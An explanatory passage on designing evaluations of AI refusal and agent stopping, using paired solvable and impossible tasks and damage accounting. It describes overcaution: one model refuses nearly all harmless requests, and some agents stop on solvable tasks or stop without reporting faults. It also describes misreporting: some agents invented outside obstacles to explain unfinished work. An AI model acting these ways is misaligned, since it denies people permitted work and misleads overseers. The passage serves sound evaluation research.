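Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one model refuses 98% of both harmful and harmless requests, while another refuses 95% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. On a test with only harmful requests, the first model looks slightly safer. Subtracting each model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its rate on harmful ones gives 91 points for the second model and 0 for the first, which hasn't learned to tell the two kinds of request apart.

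A model that refuses may also still have the ability to answer. Che and colleagues' refusing model could answer easy questions when forced to, and their larger model started answering again during further training. A model that has become passive in general could likewise show dangerous abilities again after a change of prompt or more training. Che and colleagues didn't test dangerous requests, so their results are a reason to check for this problem but don't show how often it occurs.

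### How to test whether stopping was justified

A useful test would pair each solvable task with an impossible one that looks the same at first. For example, two customers could ask for the same ticket change when only one ticket allows it. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that never acts scores zero, and so does one that always changes the ticket. If an agent is right 80% of the time on each kind of task, and its errors on the two are independent, it gets credit for 64% of the pairs.

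Zhu and colleagues recommend including an automatic solver to confirm that tasks are set up correctly, which would show that the solvable half can be solved. They also recommend making the expected final state too complex for a trivial change to produce. The second recommendation doesn't help with an impossible request, where the expected state is no change, so the grader also has to examine what the agent found out and told the customer.

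On the impossible tasks, the agent should report that it stopped and give the true reason. Some agents have invented outside problems to explain unfinished work, so the grader has to compare the stated obstacle with the real one.

The test should also measure the damage that accumulates while nobody acts. Suppose a fault causes 10 units of damage per hour and a technician takes two hours to respond. If the agent can't repair the fault but reports it immediately, the total damage is 20 units. If the agent stops without reporting the fault, and someone discovers it 24 hours later and then calls the technician, the total is 260. An evaluation that records only whether the agent attempted the repair would rate both agents as equally cautious. Comparing each agent with a simple maintenance rule, as well as with doing nothing, would show how much damage a competent caretaker could have prevented.

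When an agent stops on a solvable task, the experimenter can rerun the task and require the agent to continue. If it then succeeds without causing harm, it was wrong to stop. If it fails or breaks something, stopping was reasonable for that agent, even though a more capable one should have continued.
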